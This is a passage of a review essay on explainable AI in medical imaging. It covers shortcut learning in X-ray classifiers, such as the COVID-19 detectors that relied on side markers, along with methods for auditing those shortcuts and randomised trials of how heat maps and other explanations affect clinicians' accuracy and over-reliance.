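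A gap of 0.225 is large, and the view very probably contributes to it. The gap may overstate the classifier's reliance on the view, though, because disease in patients imaged at the bedside is often more advanced and easier to see. Huang and colleagues ruled out three other possible shortcuts because their gaps were below 0.05, a limit they had set beforehand. The gap for film rotation was 0.046, but its confidence interval extended to 0.062, so ruling it out is less certain. The search also cannot detect a shortcut based on a variable that nobody recorded.

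### The COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such classifiers to find out what they had learned. Their main training set combined 408 COVID-19 images, collected largely from figures in scientific papers, with NIH X-rays of other patients. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

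The evidence that the classifiers were faulty came from external data. They lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Simpler networks did no better. The drop persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted only COVID-19 images on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so different labelling was not the main cause.

The explanations suggested which shortcuts were responsible. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters marking left and right, arrows drawn on the images, the image borders and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues also trained GANs to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and back. The GANs changed the opacity of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also the letters and borders. Because the GANs learned from the two image collections and not from the classifiers, their changes alone show only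 how the collections differ. Averaging the images in each collection shows some of the same differences. The researchers therefore tested the classifiers on the altered images, and the diagnoses reliably changed.

Editing the X-rays then confirmed two of the suspected shortcuts. When the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 in the negative one rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners also raised the predicted odds more than almost all random patches did.

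Testing on external data alone would have missed some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view just as well at new hospitals, and that patient positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in both of their datasets. A classifier that used such cues could pass an external test, which is a good reason to use explanations as well. But the explanations did not reveal shortcuts unaided here, because the external failure and the way the data were collected had already given the researchers reason to look for differences between sources.

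*Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) also uses generated X-rays to look for real confounders. A radiologist identified confounders such as catheters in the generated images, and three radiologists then found the same confounders in a large share of the real X-rays. This confirms that the shortcuts were available in the data, but it doesn't show how much a particular classifier uses them.

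### Cues without a clear location

Heat maps are unusually well suited to revealing a tag because it is visible, small and separate from the anatomy. Scanner texture and the effects of sex or age on an image can overlap the tissue that a classifier should examine. A heat map highlighting the lungs would then look reassuring even if the classifier were responding to the scanner.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, planted this kind of cue by choosing which images to include. They trained pneumonia classifiers on data in which 90% of the positive X-rays came from one view, and reversed the link between view and pneumonia in the test set. The AUROC was 0.20, far worse than guessing, compared with 0.76 when there was no link. They then retrained the network with methods that discourage it from using anything outside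 the radiologists' boxes.

| Training method | AUROC with the link reversed | Overlap (IoU) of Integrated Gradients with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the boxes | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Penalty if scrambling the outside changes the representation | 0.68 | 0.02 |

When the cue was reversed, the network with the best maps did no better than guessing, while the one with the worst maps performed best. An auditor relying on the maps would have chosen the wrong network. All the overlaps are very low, and Viviano and colleagues caution that their samples were small and the planted links extreme. Still, the results fit their suggestion that the cause of a failure may not have a specific location.

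Comparing maps across many images and several networks can reveal more. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, trained a classifier for pleural effusion on X-rays in which 99.5% of the patients with an effusion were women and 99.5% of those without one were men. Their method, OSCAR, needs two further networks, one that detects effusions and learned from balanced data, and one that predicts sex. It works as follows:

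1. It makes a heat map of every test image for each of the three networks and divides the maps into regions.
2. It ranks the regions of each map by their average heat and takes each region's median rank over all images, which gives one ranking per network.
3. It removes from the audited network's ranking, and from the sex network's, whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict.
4. It computes the correlation between the two remainders. A high value means that the audited network departs from the balanced one towards regions that are useful for recognising sex.

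The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92 for chest X-rays, and 0.89 for a similar test with Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. The chest X-ray correlation fell towards zero as Achara and colleagues made the training data more balanced. A probe for sex was much less informative for one of their two chest X-ray networks, where its AUROC fell only from 0.924 after the most biased training to 0.909 after balanced training. For the other network, it fell from 0.877 to 0.758.

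OSCAR can therefore detect a cue that a radiologist would not see in any single map. But the auditor has to suspect that the network uses sex as a shortcut, have every patient's sex recorded, and have enough suitable images to train two more networks. A scanner texture that affected every region equally might leave no consistent ranking to compare. Because OSCAR summarises the whole test set, it could also miss a cue that matters only for a few patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) raises a related concern that existing heat-map audits can hide shortcuts that change location or appear only in some subsets of images.

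### When the explanation shows nothing wrong

How reassuring a normal-looking explanation is depends on how often the method would have exposed a shortcut. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the classifier relies on a shortcut. Let d be the chance that the method reveals such a shortcut and a the chance that it raises a false alarm on a clean classifier. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a shortcut becomes

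p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

Suppose p is 20% and a is 10%. If the method reveals 80% of visible tags, finding nothing lowers the probability of a tag shortcut from 20% to about 5%. If it reveals only 15% of shortcuts based on scanner texture, finding nothing lowers the probability of a texture shortcut only to 19%. When d equals a, the audit does not change the probability, which is roughly the case for SmoothGrad on the knee X-rays.

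A developer can estimate d and a by training several clean and contaminated copies of a classifier and having auditors examine them without knowing which is which. The estimates apply only to cues like the planted ones, so a good result with tags doesn't show that the method works on texture. A hospital that has bought a finished product can instead check it without explanations, by adding tags to its own X-rays or comparing the product's errors across scanners, views and patient groups.

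## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Hospitals usually show clinicians explanations in the hope that they will accept more of the AI's correct diagnoses and reject more of its wrong ones. Researchers test this by giving clinicians the AI's advice with and without an explanation and comparing their decisions. Papers often fail to distinguish four outcomes: whether clinicians like the explanation, whether they trust the AI more, how often they are correct when the AI is right, and how often they are correct when the AI is wrong.

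The last two determine overall accuracy. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, then

accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

An explanation that only makes clinicians more likely to follow the AI's advice raises their accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy still rises if the AI is usually right, so a rise does not show that clinicians have become better at spotting its mistakes.

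### Liking and trust

Doctors tend to like explanations, as the five who rated Gale and colleagues' hip-fracture sentences did. Many also say that explanations increase their trust. Four of the seven imaging studies in the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* linked explanations to higher trust. In one survey of pathologists, 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. Such answers do not show whether the extra trust was justified.

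Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, measured both trust and accuracy. They asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from moles in three rounds: alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, then with the diagnosis and an explanation. The AI was interpretable by design. It looked for named features, such as grey patterns, and diagnosed a melanoma if it found at least two. The explanation listed the features and outlined where they were. Only the outlines, which came from Grad-CAM, were post-hoc.

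In a study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI's diagnosis raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation raised it only to 73.2%, which was not significant (p = 0.34). But the explanation increased clinicians' trust in the AI by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%.

These two increases look too large. Going by the paper's mean scores, trust rose from about 6.7 to 7.0 and confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8, roughly 3.5% each. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage changes for individual images, and such averages are biased upwards. If a score goes from 4 to 8 on one image and from 8 to 4 on another, the average change is +25%, although the mean score is unchanged. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice may account for part of the rise.

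Clinicians' trust in the AI depended much more on whether they agreed with it than on its stated confidence. Mean trust was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. It was almost the same when the AI reported uncertainty (6.96) as when it was confident (6.95), although the uncertainty should have made them more cautious.

### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found a clearer gain in accuracy. They asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, and randomly assigned each to see either an AI's score alone or the score with a post-hoc heat map. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% without the map and 83.8% with it, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came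 from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 32% to 23% of the X-rays without a lesion. The maps did not slow the radiologists down.

A randomised experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, compared two kinds of explanation for advice on chest X-rays. One was a box around the suspicious area, and the other was a typical X-ray with the same diagnosis. Radiologists created the explanations to imitate an AI's, so neither kind came from a real classifier. Each physician judged eight cases, and the advice was wrong in two of them. No group received the advice without an explanation.

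The table gives the share of correct decisions in these experiments. The melanoma study has only two possible diagnoses, so a clinician who agrees with a wrong AI is also wrong.

| Clinicians | Conditions compared | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 radiologists | score alone → score with post-hoc heat map | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| 220 physicians | typical X-ray → box (both composed by radiologists) | 85.3% → 92.8% | 26.1% → 23.6% |
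| 116 clinicians, melanoma or mole | diagnosis alone → diagnosis with named features from an interpretable model | not reported separately | 37.0% → 32.1% |

In all three experiments, clinicians did slightly worse with the second condition when the AI was wrong. None of these declines is certain on its own. The p-values were 0.39 for the physicians and 0.13 for the melanoma study, and the AI in the lung study was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays. But nothing in the table suggests that explanations helped clinicians catch the AI's mistakes.

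The heat maps still helped the radiologists overall. On average, each radiologist followed the AI on about 4.4 more of the 45 X-rays where it was right, and accepted its mistake on about 0.35 more of the five where it was wrong. At these rates, the maps would raise overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than 42% of the time. A hospital might still reject them if the extra mistakes were missed cancers.

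Most trials are too small to measure what happens when the AI is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 57.7% to 50.8%, a trial needs about 800 readings with wrong advice in each group. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, that requires about 8,000 readings per group. Senoner and colleagues' radiologists made 5,650 in total. The number needed is even higher in practice, because readings by the same person or of the same image are correlated.

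Researchers can deliberately make an AI worse so that it gives wrong advice more often. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes an experiment of this kind that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI rated each cause, and half of the clinicians also saw a post-hoc heat map of the chest X-ray.

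Without AI, the clinicians were about 73% accurate. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The team also trained biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat maps showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant parts of the image, but clinicians who saw the maps did not regain the lost accuracy.

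### Clinicians respond differently

An average effect can hide opposite effects on different clinicians. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, studied ten UK clinicians, nine of them sonographers, who estimated from ultrasound images how many days a pregnancy had lasted. The AI, an interpretable model much like ProtoPNet, compared parts of each image with parts of its training images. The clinicians worked first alone, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation made of example images and heat maps.

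The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second fall was not significant (p = 0.6). The AI's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. They usually work from measurements and had no training in estimating age by eye, so these results may not apply to tasks in which clinicians are expert.

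Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is how far the advice changes someone's decision. They measure reliance with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the AI estimates 220 and the sonographer settles on 213, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 13/20 = 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 before the explanations and 0.71 with them, which was not a significant change. Trust did not change significantly either, though the answers leaned towards less trust. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale (p = 0.084).

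The individual results varied much more. One clinician agreed with the AI on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians became less accurate. Those who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to reduce their errors more, with a correlation of −0.74 between the rating and the change in error. But they gave this rating at the end, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit.

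Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, studied 28 clinicians who worked on breast cancer and also found no link between their behaviour and their age, gender or experience. More explanation did not always improve their trust or their diagnoses. In the melanoma study, though, clinicians who knew more about examining skin lesions under magnification gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2).

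The sonographers seem to have known whether the explanations helped them, but the 220 physicians apparently did not notice an effect. They rated the boxes about as useful as the typical X-rays and were about equally confident in their diagnoses with either. Yet they accepted the advice faster when it came with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. A hospital that only asks its doctors whether an explanation influences them could therefore miss over-reliance.

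### Reading the explanation as its makers meant it

Showing clinicians an explanation relies on them reading it as its makers intended. A heat map is meant to show which area the classifier relied on, so that the clinician can check whether it should have. But a clinician can easily take the map to show where the disease is.

The Michigan experiment is a hard test of this assumption. For elderly patients, the biased model's heat maps highlighted signs of low bone density. Clinicians could benefit from the maps only if they noticed that the highlighted area was irrelevant to pneumonia, understood that the model had used it, and concluded that the advice was unreliable. Jabbour says the problem is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that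 an AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Clinicians who don't know this may see a coloured patch over the bones as an imprecise map rather than a warning. The maps failed to protect patients from the model's bias, even though they may have been faithful to the model.

Clinicians can also read too much into an accurate description. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that correct explanations led people to agree with the AI when it was wrong, and that explanations with many errors made people perform worse when the AI was right. For example, an AI might wrongly diagnose pneumonia when a pale patch on an X-ray has another cause. The explanation "there is an opacity in the right lower lung" would be true, and a clinician who sees the opacity might take it as support for the diagnosis.

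This is a problem for interpreters trained only to describe the patient correctly, such as Gale and colleagues' sentence writer. A better description of the image might make a wrong diagnosis beside it more convincing. An explanation can help a clinician detect errors only if it looks different when the AI is wrong, and Chapagai and colleagues' heat maps did not reliably look different.

Senoner and colleagues' other experiment suggests when people can detect errors. They gave 48 factory workers the same kind of choice about circuit boards, and here the heat maps helped with both correct and wrong predictions. The workers followed 98.6% of correct predictions, up from 93.5%, and overruled 96.9% of wrong ones, up from 86.4%. The difference is probably that a worker who looks at the highlighted spot can easily see whether a component is missing. A radiologist who looks at a faint shadow over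 a rib may still be unsure whether it is a lesion, and the colour can influence the decision.

The format also affects which errors a reader can find. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an interview study about judging how far a cancer has spread, radiologists could use one explanation to check individual lesions but not to evaluate how the AI reached the overall stage. They trusted a second explanation most, because it followed clinical reasoning, although it took more mental effort. A third, more abstract format often undermined their trust, and when it exposed errors in the overall decision they lost confidence in the AI, which may be an appropriate response.

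### The arguments for interpretable models and for validation

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with separate explanations. She reasoned that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some respect (quoted in Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*).

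Rudin's argument shows that a simpler explanation has to leave something out, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, "the score falls by 0.3 when the pacemaker is erased" can be true of a classifier without describing the rest of its behavior. A class activation map can account for a logit exactly without explaining how the network computed its activations. The argument is stronger against an interpreter that is a simplified copy of the classifier, because the copy and the classifier can give different predictions for the same patient.

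She also objects that a heat map shows only which parts of the image the network uses, not why. Chanda and colleagues point out that readers then supply a reason and tend to choose one that confirms the diagnosis.

Interpretable models can show the reason for a prediction without a post-hoc method, but the trials do not show that clinicians make better decisions with them. The named features in the melanoma study and the example images in the ultrasound study came from interpretable models, and neither improved accuracy significantly over the AI's advice alone, whereas the post-hoc heat maps for lung lesions did. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found a different pattern across 51 studies. In several of them, explanations based on examples or concepts went with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and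 objective measures, while heat maps and similar methods more often improved only opinions. They call the evidence methodologically fragile, and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

None of the trials described here refutes Rudin, because none compared an interpretable model with a post-hoc explanation of an equally accurate black box. Her argument also applies to developers, who have a better chance of finding a fault before any clinician relies on the model if they can read its actual rules. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* similarly favors interpretable models when they perform comparably, but keeps post-hoc methods for auditing the black boxes already in use.

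Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) are sceptical of current explanations in general. They argue that explaining how a model reached an output does not show that a clinician should accept it for a particular patient. Nicolson and colleagues note that Ghassemi's group recommends rigorous validation, inside and outside the hospital where the model was developed, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations.

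The Michigan results support them. The heat maps did not protect clinicians from a model biased by age, whereas a developer who measured the model's false alarms separately for patients over 80 would very likely have found the bias. But validation only gives an error rate for a group of patients, so a clinician cannot know from it whether the model is wrong about a particular patient. Validation at a new hospital can also miss shortcuts that work equally well there, as DeGrave and colleagues found with the COVID-19 classifiers.

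Chanda and colleagues reply that clinicians need transparency as well as validation to build justified trust. In their own study, however, clinicians' trust rose without a significant gain in accuracy, and they agreed slightly more often with the AI's wrong diagnoses. This makes it doubtful that the extra trust was justified.

### The defence of post-hoc explanation

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a black box's reasoning, but they argue that an explanation can be useful without replicating that reasoning.

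The first is a comparison with people, which Gale and colleagues also made. Doctors rely every day on experts' explanations that may not match how those experts reached their judgements. People's explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence. Hatherley and colleagues therefore see no good reason to hold machines to a higher standard.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that false representations can produce real understanding. Scientists, for example, learn from idealised models that they know to be untrue. Similarly, an approximate explanation may help a doctor predict how the AI's output would change if the patient's data changed. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved this ability. They call this functional understanding, and say it helps a doctor decide how much weight to give the AI and explain the decision to the patient.

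They argue on practical grounds that explanations improve the joint performance of clinicians and AI. Their main medical evidence is the 4.7-point gain among the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study. They add that explanations can help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, even without revealing the shortcut behind an error.

Finally, they argue that post-hoc explanations can help justify a decision. A doctor can combine them with "institutional explanations" of how the company designed the system, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with clinicians, as well as with information about the system's reliability and known weak points. They see the black-box problem as a collection of problems, so they consider it unfair to reject a tool because it does not solve all of them.

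The trials are the most direct evidence on the practical argument. The lung-lesion result is good evidence that post-hoc heat maps can improve accuracy, and the 1.5-point difference between the Michigan groups with and without maps is consistent with this. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists received advice from GPT-4, a general language model, with its errors left in, and performed best when the advice included step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning need not show how the model reached its answer, so this result fits the view that an explanation can help without being faithful.

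The claim that explanations help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones is much weaker. To support it, Hatherley and colleagues quote Senoner and colleagues, who say that experts with explanations more often overruled wrong predictions. This was true of the factory workers, but the radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions with heat maps (50.8%) than without them (57.7%). Hatherley and colleagues also cite work outside these trials in which explanations reduced over-reliance, and acknowledge other work in which explanations increased it. This evidence gives little reason to expect explanations to help clinicians detect more of the AI's errors on medical images.

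None of the trials tested functional understanding. To test it, researchers would have to ask clinicians to predict how the AI's score would change if, say, the heart were narrower or the pacemaker were missing, then check those predictions against the classifier's output. They could do this with counterfactual images, which Lang and colleagues have so far shown to expert panels mainly to generate hypotheses.

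The melanoma study gives some support to the comparison with human experts. When clinicians picked the features that explained their diagnoses, the average overlap between two clinicians was only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as between a clinician and the AI (0.27). Human explanations are evidently not a fixed standard. But the comparison does not show that adding an explanation to an AI's advice improves care, which a hospital can measure directly.

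The argument about justification is partly ethical, and trials cannot settle that part. But much of its support comes from the information about design and reliability, which is close to what Ghassemi and colleagues want. Hatherley and colleagues also discuss a manager who cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal but really fears for their own position. Lack of money is a good justification, but they concede that it is a poor guide to action, since more money would not change the manager's mind. Similarly, if an explanation attributes a diagnosis to a shadow in the lung when the model has responded to the patient's age, another scan without the shadow would not change the model's diagnosis.

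Cognitive forcing is a proposed way to reduce over-reliance by interrupting quick acceptance of the advice. For example, the software could make doctors wait 30 seconds or enter their own diagnosis first. In one study, 220 physicians had to open the X-ray before they saw the advice, but they did not have to commit to a diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, they were correct only about a quarter of the time, so opening the image first is not enough to prevent over-reliance. A trial that requires doctors to enter a diagnosis first would have to record that diagnosis and count how often wrong advice changed a correct one.
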